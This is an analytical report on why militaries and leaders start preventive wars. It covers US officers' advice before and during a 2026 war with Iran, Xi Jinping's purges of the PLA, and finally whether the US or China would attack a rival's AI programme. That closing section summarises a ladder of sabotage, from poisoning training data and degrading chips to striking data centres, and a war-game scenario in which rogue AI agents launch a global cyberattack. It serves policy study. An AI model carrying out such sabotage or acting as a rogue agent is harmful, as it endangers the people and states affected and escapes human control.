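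The record is also better evidence about the air force than about officers in general. When a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested in 1954 that the United States bring on a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs, General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, objected that this went against everything the country stood for. He may have been more principled than Twining, but their services also had different interests. The air force would have done the bombing, while the army would have had to face the Soviet advance in Europe and then occupy the territory that remained.

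Sagan sees the same division between officers and civilians over China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Joint Chiefs expected a Chinese bomb to markedly affect American security, while senior State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious. But this case fits his theory less well, because Kennedy and Bundy, both civilians, were interested in an attack, and LeMay doubted that open force was realistic.

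### Officers' advice in crises

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), the political scientist Richard Betts found that when presidents were deciding whether to use force, American officers were, on the whole, no more eager to intervene than civilian advisers. The officers were also often divided. In 1954, Radford wanted to bomb the Vietnamese forces besieging the French at Dien Bien Phu, but Ridgway opposed him. When China entered the Korean War in November 1950, both Truman's military and civilian advisers recommended against using the atomic bomb there.

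Betts found that officers had the most influence when they advised against fighting. A likely reason is that a president will be blamed for ignoring a general's warning if the war goes badly, but can usually defend rejecting a call for war by saying that peace was worth preserving.

These findings are compatible with Sagan's, because most Cold War crises were about defending an ally or responding to an attack, and few offered a chance to stop a rival from growing stronger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closer to offering one, since the Soviet missiles would become more dangerous once they were ready to fire. The Joint Chiefs recommended a large air attack followed by an invasion, but Kennedy chose a blockade. Several civilian officials also wanted an air strike at first, but the chiefs kept pressing for an attack after most of the civilians had changed their minds.

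American officers may be cautious because they have seen combat, or because civilians can punish them for a failed war. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) tested these explanations by comparing countries. Countries run by soldiers should start fewer militarised disputes if military experience produces caution, but more if civilian oversight does. Sechser found that states under military rule were significantly more likely to start disputes, and that strong civilian control made states less likely to do so on average.

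This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers are naturally peaceful, but it does not show what officers advise. A general who governs a country also has to survive as a politician, as Argentina's junta had to in 1982. The threats that tend to bring soldiers to power could also explain the disputes. *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force* (2026) still describes the cross-national findings as mixed.

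### Whether to fight, how to fight and how fast to escalate

Much of the disagreement disappears once the decision to go to war is separated from the decision about how to fight it. An officer can oppose a war and still want to fight it with overwhelming force from the first day. Both preferences may come from a dislike of half-measures, which put soldiers at risk without a good chance of winning.

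PoliSciData's *Veterans in U.S. Elite Reduce Military Force Initiation* summarises a study by the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi of American disputes between 1816 and 1992. They found that when more of its political leaders were veterans, the United States started fewer disputes but escalated further once a dispute had begun. Veterans are not serving officers, but their views on force were closer to officers' views than to those of other civilians.

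Betts's cases also support this. Once the United States had decided to fight, its officers rarely wanted to use less force than the civilians did, and they wanted to use it sooner. In 1964 the Joint Chiefs proposed bombing 94 targets in North Vietnam in quick succession, while President Johnson and his defense secretary preferred to increase the pressure in steps. The chiefs argued that gradual bombing would give the enemy time to adapt, but Johnson was afraid of bringing China into the war.

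A preventive strike combines all of these decisions. Officers who doubt that a single raid will work may propose a much larger campaign, either because they want one or because they hope its size will dissuade the president from attacking. The same plan can therefore come from an officer who favors war or one who opposes it, and a historian who finds it in an archive may not be able to tell which.

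### Advice before and during the war with Iran

On 17 February 2026, six days after Netanyahu made his case for war in the White House, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave Trump and his senior officials a much less optimistic assessment. He told them that defending Israel and supplying Ukraine had used up important munitions, and that a lack of allied support would increase the danger to American forces, according to Daily Herald's *Trump's top general foresees acute risks in an attack on Iran*, a Washington Post report. At the Pentagon he also raised the size and complexity of a campaign and the likelihood of American casualties. Kemp and Dunlop (2026) relate in *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks* that other newspapers reported similar warnings, including one about a prolonged war.

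Trump called the reports false and wrote that Caine thought a war with Iran would be "something easily won". That contradicted what anonymous sources had told the Post about Caine's advice. The sources may have wanted to protect the armed forces from blame, but the reports appeared five days before the attack, so the warnings were not invented after the war went badly. Caine's office did not deny the warnings. It said that he advises civilian leaders confidentially on their options and the risks of each.

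According to *Joint Chiefs Chairman Warns Trump of Significant Risks if US Attacks Iran* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, Caine fully supported the raid that captured Venezuela's president but was a "reluctant warrior" over Iran. His objections were about missiles, bases and losses. The reports do not describe him arguing that Iran could be deterred or that preventive war was wrong. Even the allies mattered partly for practical reasons, since Arab governments had said that the United States could not use their bases for an attack. He might have objected much less if stocks of interceptors had been full. This fits the second of Sagan's reasons quite well, although here narrow military thinking favoured caution.

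Caine's warnings did not stop the war, perhaps because he never opposed it outright. A person familiar with his conversations said that Caine would support whatever the president decided and did not want to seem to rule out any option. Israel's security chiefs resisted far more openly when Netanyahu wanted to attack Iran between 2010 and 2012.

Caine seems to have faced the same difficulty during the war. Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran* (2026) reports that he and the vice president questioned further escalation at a White House meeting on 24 July. Ynetnews' *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting, says that Caine was privately looking for a way out of the war and doubted that bombing alone could achieve Trump's aims. Yet he reportedly also told Trump, "We could absolutely wreck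 them." One source accused him of "pulling punches" with the president. His spokesman rejected such anonymous accounts.

O'Neill (2026), in *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, asks whether Caine softened his advice to keep his access to Trump, and whether doing so defeats the purpose of having access. A general who is too blunt may lose influence. But a president who hears a warning and a promise of success in the same meeting can choose which one to remember.

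The war also divided the armed forces. One of CNN's sources said that only "elements of CENTCOM", or Central Command, which was running the war, supported a larger attack in July. Trump backed away from that attack after allies in the region warned that Iran might hit their energy facilities. In August the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered some forces to stay longer in the Middle East. The commanders responsible for Europe, Asia and Latin America formally disagreed, as did the head of the navy, meaning that they objected but would carry out the order, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026). The war had taken their ships and aircraft, and barely a quarter of the navy's destroyers were ready to deploy. The army and air force agreed to the extension but warned that it was risky.

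Each command's interests explain this pattern more easily than a general military liking for war. The headquarters doing the fighting wanted more of it, and those giving up ships for it wanted it to end. Officers outside the Middle East also had good strategic reasons to object, because they had to deter China and Russia with the forces that remained.

### When military preferences matter

Military enthusiasm for preventive war is most dangerous when civilians cannot refuse. In 1887 Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted to attack Russia before it grew stronger, but the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, would not allow it. Bismarck always opposed fighting a war merely because it might come later, since he could not "look into Providence's cards" (quoted in Silverstone). In the spring of 1914 Moltke's nephew, by then chief of staff himself, asked the foreign secretary to bring about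 a war before Russia finished rearming. The foreign secretary refused, but within months the government took risks in the Balkans that led to war.

The chief of staff could go directly to the Kaiser in both years, so the formal rules had hardly changed. Bismarck had the personal authority to overrule the generals. His successors had much less, and they also shared some of the generals' fear of Russia, so weak civilian control was only part of the problem.

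In Pakistan, officers have ruled the country directly for much of its history. Military rule made preventive war easier to start, but generals still disagreed about when to fight. In 1962, senior commanders urged President Ayub Khan, himself a general, to attack India while the Indian army was fighting China, but he refused. In 1965 his government did attack, in what Sagan calls a preventive war to take Kashmir before India completed a military build-up.

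Civilians also need a way to check what officers tell them. When Radford offered to guarantee victory if war came soon enough, the president could judge the promise himself because he had commanded the Allied armies in Europe. Most leaders have to rely on other experts. In the 1950s the air force planned to respond to a crisis by sending its nuclear bombers to overseas bases, where a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found the flaw, but the bomber command resisted their advice until they took it directly to senior air force leaders. Sagan suggests that officers who expect to strike first see little reason to protect their forces against attack. Those exposed forces then give the country another reason to strike first. A civilian party that controls the army, as in China, may still depend on officers for these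 judgements.

The plans that armed forces prepare can matter as much as the advice they give. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, and told the younger Moltke to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke answered that this was impossible, because the army's only current plan began with an attack in the west.

By offering a leader only a large strike, the armed forces can cause a bigger war than necessary or prevent an attack altogether. A leader who would prefer a small strike may still choose the large one over doing nothing, but will choose peace if the large strike seems worse than no attack. The Joint Chiefs' plan for bombing China's nuclear sites in 1963 may have discouraged an attack in this way, because it was far larger than the quiet operation Kennedy had in mind.

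## Who in China could decide on a preventive attack?

Xi Jinping could probably order a preventive attack with less resistance than any Chinese leader since Mao Zedong. He leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Six generals joined him on the commission in 2022, and by December 2026 he had purged five of them. It is less clear whether the purges make an attack more likely, because they removed both the officers best placed to object and those best able to plan and lead a war.

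### How the party controls the army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile forces, serves the Communist Party rather than the state. The party and the state each have a Central Military Commission, but the two normally have the same members, and the party chooses them. The defence minister deals with foreign governments and commands no troops.

Political commissars, the officers responsible for loyalty, indoctrination and appointments, serve alongside commanders and usually have the same rank. A unit's commander and commissar both sit on its party committee, which makes the important decisions collectively, though the commander can act first in an emergency.

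Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, has the final say. The 1982 constitution gives the chairman overall responsibility for the commission's work. According to *The Danger in the Middle* (Wuthnow 2026), Xi's predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, left most of the important decisions to the senior general on the commission. Xi has insisted on making them himself.

Xi is also almost the only civilian who oversees the army. Commissars, auditors and anti-corruption inspectors are all soldiers, so the PLA largely polices itself. In *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, Saunders describes a tacit bargain going back to Deng Xiaoping, in which the party let the army run its own affairs in return for political loyalty. He thinks the latest purges may have ended it.

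State bodies matter much less than the party. The constitution gives the National People's Congress, China's legislature, the power to decide on war and peace, but the party controls the legislature, and China has fought its wars without declaring them. It called its soldiers in Korea volunteers and described its attacks on India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 as counter-attacks in self-defence.

### How an order to attack would travel

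Outsiders know the formal chain of command fairly well but very little about the discussions behind it.

| Step | What outsiders know | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Xi consults other party leaders | He leads the Politburo Standing Committee, whose six other members are civilians | He would want their agreement, if only to share the blame for a failure |
| Xi gives the order | The chairman has the final say in the Central Military Commission | Zhang Shengmin, its only other member, would not resist |
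| Officers carry it out | The Joint Staff Department coordinates, and five regional theatre commands lead forces from all the services | Officers in temporary posts would be slow to object |
| State bodies respond | A 2005 law lets the cabinet and the commission decide to use force against Taiwan and inform the legislature promptly | The legislature would accept any other attack just as easily |

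The best evidence about who could make this decision comes from 1950 and 1979. In October 1950 Mao convened the Politburo to discuss entering the Korean War, and most of those who spoke had doubts. Lin Biao, one of his best generals, did not want to command the troops. Mao got his way with the help of Peng Dehuai, who took command instead. In 1979 Deng drove the decision to invade Vietnam, although Hua Guofeng chaired both the party and the Central Military Commission. Personal authority mattered more than titles in both cases, and Xi now has both the authority and the titles.

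Preparing for a full-scale war would involve thousands of officers, some of whom could raise problems. Far fewer people would need to know about a missile strike on a single site, and fewer still about a cyber attack. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, could probably carry out sabotage without the army.

### The purges, 2023 to 2026

Xi first purged the military soon after he took power in 2012. Saunders writes that those purges removed generals loyal to Xi's rivals and weakened resistance to his reforms, but left most senior operational commanders in place. The second round began with the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, and reached almost everyone at the top.

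| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Xi replaces the commander and the commissar of the Rocket Force |
| October 2023 | Li Shangfu loses his post as defence minister |
| June 2024 | The party expels Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe |
| November 2024 | The defence ministry announces an investigation of Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work |
| October 2025 | The party expels nine senior officers, including Miao and He Weidong, a vice chairman of the commission |
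| January 2026 | The defence ministry announces investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department |

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals who had been officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or possibly purged. These included 41 of the 47 officers who held the rank of general in 2022 or were promoted to it later. The figure of 65 is uncertain because it relies on officers' absence from meetings they should have attended, and at least one missing commander later reappeared.

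Corruption was a real problem, especially in the Rocket Force's purchasing, but it does not explain why some officers were purged and others were not. Zhang Youxia had seemed safe because his father was a close friend of Xi's father and he was the most senior officer with combat experience. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), the official charges include disloyalty, forming cliques and taking bribes for promotions. In *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge*, Tang (2026) reads other official statements as evidence that Zhang resisted Xi's plans for training. On this account, Zhang's timetable did not fit Xi's 2027 deadline for the PLA to be able to invade Taiwan. Saunders suspects that Xi had stopped believing that trusted generals could run the army for him. Nobody outside the leadership can say which reason mattered most.

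The courts and the party punished the most senior officers during 2026. In May, Li and Wei received suspended death sentences (The Jakarta Post, *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes two generals*, 2026). On 28 August, Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state commission (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The Politburo approved their expulsion from the party on 21 September and sent their cases to military prosecutors. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) reports 33 party expulsions on 29 October.

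That was the last day of a meeting of the Central Committee, the party's wider leadership. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 full members attended. The party had elected 205 four years earlier. The committee also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He is a political commissar who has never led troops in combat, and he helped run the purges. Saunders cites evidence that Zhang Shengmin was himself under investigation in 2023, and concludes that he turned on his colleagues.

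In December 2026 the commission consists of Xi and one general, with five of its seven seats empty. Xi has begun to fill posts lower down. In July he promoted two officers to general, and the Winnipeg Free Press's *China’s military promotes 2 new generals after anti-corruption purge thins ranks* (2026) suggested that they might be candidates for the empty seats. By August new generals were running several key commands, although CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many senior posts.

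The party will hold its next congress in the second half of 2027, according to China Military's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting resolution on persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance* (2026). Congresses normally choose a new commission. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), does not expect Xi to fill the empty seats before the 2027 congress.

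### A weaker army, but fewer people to object

The purges could delay a war by leaving Xi with a military he does not trust to win one. The Lowy Institute's *Xi's military purges will make him wary of invading Taiwan* argues this, and Wuthnow agrees that the purges could have this effect over the next year or two. Of the 43 purged generals and admirals on one US government list, 29 were senior operational commanders. Two had led the theatre command that would fight over Taiwan.

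Lin and colleagues found some signs of disruption. In 2024 the PLA took three or four days to start large exercises around Taiwan after actions by the island's government. In 2025 it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and the most complex kind stopped. This evidence is suggestive but thin, since there were only two large Taiwan exercises a year, and Beijing may have had diplomatic reasons to wait. The PLA's overall activity in the region increased in 2025.

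The opposite argument is that Xi has removed the people who could have stopped him. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) explains that party officials, not generals, would normally lead an attempt to remove a Chinese leader, but they would need support from military officers. A purged officer loses his troops, contacts and reputation, and others avoid him. Across many countries, a successful attempt to remove a leader is nearly 13% less likely if the leader has purged the military in the previous three years. Some of that difference may exist because leaders purge their armies only when they already feel safe, as Sudduth's account suggests.

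The purges could also worsen the problem Weeks describes, in which subordinates keep bad news from the leader. GZERO Media (2026) pointed out that the purges weaken the PLA and also make people less likely to tell Xi that it is weaker. If Tang is right about Zhang Youxia, Xi has punished a general for doubting that the army would be ready on time, and other officers will have noticed.

The two-period example shows how these effects could cancel out. If a purge reduces the chance of winning now from 0.7 to 0.55, below the 0.6 needed to justify an attack, the leader should wait. The case for waiting is stronger if the army will recover and have a 0.4 chance of winning later, because peace is then worth up to 1.2 instead of 1. But if the leader does not expect the army to improve, officers who overstate the present chance by more than five percentage points will cancel the purge's restraining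 effect.

A leader whose purges have damaged his army may still start a war. Stalin had thousands of Soviet officers shot or imprisoned in 1937 and 1938. In November 1939 he sent the same army into Finland, partly to gain territory that would protect Leningrad from a future German attack. The Soviet army eventually won, but lost more than 100,000 men against a much smaller country. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 after years of purges, without properly consulting his senior officers.

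A leader who plans a major war for next year has a strong reason to keep his best commanders. Sudduth notes that Saddam began to promote officers on merit when he feared losing his war with Iran. Chinese leaders promoted more officers with combat experience after American aircraft bombed their embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Xi's purges are fairly good evidence that he did not expect to start a major war in 2026 or 2027. They are much weaker evidence of what he would do if a rival suddenly seemed about to pull ahead, because he would then have to use whatever army he had.

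Wuthnow thinks the greatest danger will come in the late 2020s and early 2030s. By then a new generation of commanders should be in place, with better education and more experience of operations that combine several services. They will also owe their jobs to Xi and have less standing to argue with him. This account seems the most convincing because readiness can recover from the purges within a few years, while officers who have watched their predecessors disappear may stay wary of contradicting Xi for the rest of their careers.

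### What evidence would help?

Readiness would show signs of recovering if Xi gave the empty seats to experienced operational commanders instead of commissars and investigators, or if the PLA resumed complex exercises and could again start them within days. An end to the purges would matter most, because officers need time in their jobs to learn to work together.

It is much harder to observe whether Xi hears bad news. One clue is the army's own newspapers, which for years have criticised officers who cannot judge a situation, make a decision or deploy their troops. If that criticism disappeared while the purges continued, it would suggest that officers had become afraid to admit problems.

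Changes in how Xi supervises the army would also help. Saunders sets out four options:

1. Appoint younger generals who have weaker networks of their own.
2. Strengthen the commissars and inspectors.
3. Move and purge senior officers regularly, so that none of them becomes secure.
4. Let civilian security agencies monitor the army.

He expects mostly the first, with a little of the second. The third would keep the army weak and might frighten generals into trying to remove Xi. The fourth would reduce the army's control over what Xi learns about it, which could help him see its weaknesses. But it could also give him a second set of officials with reasons to please him.

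### Xi's security, age and succession

In Weeks's typology, China under Xi has moved from a machine towards a boss regime. The party still has a Politburo, a Central Committee and regular congresses, which could in principle remove Xi. But he ended the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, took a third term as party leader in 2022 and filled the Standing Committee with allies. Of the 35 officers he had promoted to full general since 2020, 32 appear to have come under investigation. He has met no visible resistance to this, a sign that he faces few of the constraints that define a machine.

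Xi may not control everything the army does, however. Wuthnow, in *Can Xi Jinping Control the PLA?*, argues that Xi has largely preserved the army's traditional autonomy because he needed its cooperation for his reforms. Xi can dismiss a general more easily than he can find out whether the missiles that general bought will work. But the power to dismiss generals matters more in a decision to start a war. On that decision Xi looks like a boss, even if the party still resembles a machine in other areas.

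Political insecurity is an unlikely reason for Xi to attack. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) describes a fourth term for him in 2027 as widely expected. The purges might be a sign of fear, but a weak leader could not have carried them out. If secure leaders start more crises than insecure ones, as Chiozza and Goemans found, Xi's strength is more worrying than insecurity would be.

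Xi is 73 and would be 79 at the end of a fourth term. Wuthnow expects ageing autocrats to take more risks for the sake of their legacy. The statistical evidence is less clear, since Horowitz, McDermott and Stam found that the relative risk of conflict fell with age in personalist regimes.

Succession may matter more than age. Xi has not named an heir. He was a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission for two years before he took over, and he has avoided giving any civilian that post because an obvious successor would weaken him. If he appointed a civilian vice chairman in 2027, it would be the clearest sign yet that he planned to leave. He might still keep control of the army for a while, as Jiang did for two years after giving up the party leadership.

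Wuthnow and Saunders expect the next leader to have less authority over the generals. This could give Xi a personal reason to act early. If he believes that only he can make the army fight for Taiwan, he would expect his departure to weaken China, even if its power otherwise keeps growing. Begin was in a similar position in 1981, when he expected Peres to replace him and leave the Iraqi reactor alone. But a leader can also respond by preparing a successor he trusts.

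The lack of an heir creates a different danger if Xi falls ill. Zhang Shengmin is the only other current member of the Central Military Commission, and nobody knows whether officers would accept his orders in a crisis. A rival state that feared an accident or a power struggle might be tempted to act first.

### China's past uses of force

The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in *Windows and War* (2006) that Chinese leaders have tended to use force when they saw trends turning against them, such as an opportunity disappearing or a new danger growing. In his account, fear of such trends has sometimes led China to fight much stronger countries.

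China's intervention in Korea in 1950 is the best example of a Chinese preventive attack. American-led forces were advancing towards the Chinese border. Chinese leaders thought that if these forces stayed there, China would have to keep a large army along the Yalu river for years, beside its main industrial region, without knowing when an attack might come. Mao expected to fight the United States eventually and preferred to do it in Korea. American assurances were of little use, because the American government could change its policy once its troops were in place. The case is close to the standard theory of preventive war, though China was joining a war already under way and also wanted to save an allied government. China attacked even though the United States was far richer and had nuclear weapons, while China had none.

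The 1962 war with India fits less well, because Chinese leaders feared a gradual loss of territory more than a general shift in power. India had been setting up small posts in territory that both countries claimed, and Chinese leaders believed India would continue until someone stopped it. They also suspected, probably wrongly, that India wanted to separate Tibet from China, and they expected to lose little by fighting. China attacked on 20 October, won easily, declared a ceasefire a month later and gave up much of the land it had taken.

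Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on the Ussuri in March 1969, when the Soviet Union was getting stronger along the frontier. The year before, it had invaded Czechoslovakia and claimed a right to intervene in other communist countries. Mao may have wanted to show that China would fight back. But an ambush could not reduce Soviet power, so this was at most an attempt to deter a future attack. Mao also had a domestic reason to want a foreign enemy, because the party was about to hold a congress after nearly three years of upheaval in the Cultural Revolution. If this was his plan, it went badly wrong, because by October fear of a Soviet nuclear strike had led most of China's leaders to leave Beijing.

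In 1979, Deng feared that the Soviet Union was surrounding China with hostile states. Vietnam had no prospect of overtaking China, but it had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and invaded Cambodia, a Chinese ally, the next month. Chinese troops invaded Vietnam on 17 February and left within a month, after thousands of them had died. The attack did not force Vietnam out of Cambodia.

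China's war with Vietnam also suggests that the purges may not prevent an attack. The Cultural Revolution had disrupted the PLA's training and removed many of its commanders. Deng knew the PLA was in poor condition, since in 1975 he had called it bloated, undisciplined and lazy. He attacked anyway, because he expected a short war against a smaller country and judged that nearby Soviet forces were not ready for a large war.

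All four cases involved fear of a worsening position, but only Korea comes close to a preventive war in the narrow sense. The cases show what Chinese leaders feared when they fought, but not how often the same fear led to fighting. China did not attack India after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 or several more in 1998. As Soviet forces on its northern border grew during the 1970s, China improved relations with the United States instead of starting a war. Fravel found that China also settled many border disputes by compromise.

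Xi's record is more cautious than Mao's or Deng's. He has used ships, aircraft and border troops to put pressure on China's neighbours, but Wuthnow notes that Xi has tried to avoid lethal force. The deadliest clash since he took power was with India in the Galwan valley in 2020. The two sides fought mainly with clubs and stones, and at least 24 soldiers died. This restraint is only a limited guide to how he would respond to a large and sudden shift in power, because he has not faced one. It is uncertain whether he would see an American lead in AGI as such a shift.

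## How would American and Chinese politics treat a proposal to attack a rival's AI programme?

An American or Chinese leader who wanted to sabotage a rival's AI programme in secret would meet little resistance at home. Bombing the rival's data centres would be much harder to justify, mainly because both countries have nuclear weapons. For now, neither government has a strong motive for an open attack. American leaders take AGI more seriously but think they are ahead, while Chinese leaders are behind but have not made AGI their main aim.

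### Proposals and predictions

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known prediction of such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such a system could threaten every other country's survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

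They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Saboteurs secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres' cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles hit the data centres or power plants.
5. States attack many data centres at once, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

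Hendrycks and his co-authors think missiles will probably be unnecessary, because sabotage is fairly easy. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so the developers may not realise that someone has attacked them. This secrecy makes sabotage safe for the attacker, but it also makes it a poor deterrent. Their theory of deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack, and a company that blames a failed training run on a software bug will try again.

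*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, urges the US government to rehearse deciding whether, when and how to intervene against a Chinese AGI programme, but it does not propose an attack. It also recommends preparing to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first, which would be an alternative to destroying it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should expect the loser to recognise that advantage too and consider war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games. In the last game, dangers such as misuse could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate in limiting the spread of AI.

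Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports on a board game about the AI race in which players who think their government is falling behind sometimes attack to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful systems. The players do not have to win elections or survive purges, so the game is better evidence of which arguments people find persuasive than of what governments would do.

A RAND Corporation exercise came closer to a real decision. In six sessions, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025), participants advised an imaginary American president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have already reached it and wanted government support. Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted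 a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

Nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so people who were already hawkish may have found the idea of a lasting advantage more convincing. The result is still worrying, because the normal procedures give sceptical officials a chance to object.

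### Reasons to doubt that war will come

Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of war is low. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI would know that the technology worked and might have new weapons to attack with, whereas a state trying to stop a rival's monopoly would have to risk war based on a forecast. An attack to preserve a monopoly would still be preventive, since the attacker would fear losing its lead.

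The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr raises practical objections to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also expects AI to improve in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single advance lets one country dominate the other.

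The first objection is strong against a plan to destroy a whole industry but weaker against a plan to delay one project, which may depend on a few very large data centres. The argument about small steps is only partly reassuring. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that a few people think AGI has already arrived, so governments are unlikely to agree on when a rival has crossed the line. But in Powell's model, the danger comes from the size and speed of a power shift, whether or not the shift has a clear starting point. If AI systems greatly speed up AI research, many small steps could add up to a large shift within a year or two.

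James Fearon, who developed the theory of preventive war as a commitment problem, doubts that AGI would shift power in a way that should frighten a nuclear-armed country (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*). To escape nuclear retaliation, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop every weapon the rival fired back. A disarming attack would depend on thousands of uncertain steps all succeeding, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. The rival could also add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or hide nuclear weapons inside the attacker's country.

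Nuclear weapons make an attack more dangerous and reduce the fear that would motivate one. North Korea is poor and weak, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. A nuclear-armed China would be in a far stronger position than North Korea, even without AGI.

Fearon's argument is strongest against the fear of conquest. He accepts that AGI could help a country win a fight over territory that its rival does not consider vital, and he discusses the possible use of AGI in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Governments have started preventive wars over much smaller dangers than conquest. In the same collection, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more to the risk of war than its actual capabilities. A president or party leader who does not accept Fearon's reasoning could still attack.

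### Which attacks escape domestic checks?

The higher an attack is on the ladder, the more people at home can object to it. The table's entries are inferences about AI from the earlier evidence on covert action, public opinion and military advice.

| Domestic check | Covert cyber sabotage | Open strike on data centres | Wider war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An American president needs no vote, and Xi needs only to give the order | The president's lawyers might call it limited, though the risk of escalation makes that harder | Congress should vote, but Trump fought Iran without its approval |
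| Public visibility | None unless someone exposes it | Immediate | Immediate, with heavy losses |
| Military advice | Few officers need to know, and a civilian agency could do the work | Commanders would have to plan for retaliation | Commanders would warn about losses, weapons stocks and nuclear escalation |
| Leader's belief in AGI | A suspicion may be enough | The leader must think the danger is serious and close | The leader must think the country's survival is at stake |
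| Business interests | Companies may not know, though their own systems could be next | Companies' data centres become targets | Trade and the supply of chips from Taiwan collapse |

Covert sabotage escapes nearly every political check. Its main weakness is that attacks small enough to hide may, as Mueller notes, also have limited effects. Iran, for example, kept enriching uranium after the Stuxnet attack. A leader whose sabotage fails may then consider a more visible attack. By then the leader has already decided that the rival's programme is intolerable, and the legislators and generals who might have disagreed are hearing the question for the first time.

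Secrecy could also cause a crisis by accident. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report describes another exercise in the series, the Robot Insurgency scenario, which began with a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. A company whose most important training run had failed would have similar trouble identifying the cause, and its government might retaliate for sabotage that never happened.

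Iran has already attacked data centres openly. In the first days of the 2026 war, its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, disrupting cloud services in the region. Fairly cheap weapons damaged very expensive buildings, and the attacks may make other governments more willing to list data centres as targets. But Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and its targets were commercial facilities in third countries, so the attacks are weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to a missile attack on its own territory in peacetime.

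The location of data centres could also affect these decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to put them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Mueller mentions the opposite approach of putting likely targets near civilians to make the threat of retaliation more believable. Remote sites would limit the damage if deterrence failed, but they would also make it easier for a leader to present a strike as an attack on machines rather than people. The Osirak raid was politically easy partly because so few people died.

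### The United States

Officials in Washington take AGI seriously enough that a preventive attack could find support there. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But he also said that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so, and a president who expects to stay ahead has no need to attack to avoid falling behind.

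The United States can also slow China peacefully by restricting its access to advanced chips. As long as officials think the restrictions work, anyone who proposes an attack has to explain what it would add. The argument for an attack would become much stronger if a Chinese company overtook its American rivals despite the restrictions.

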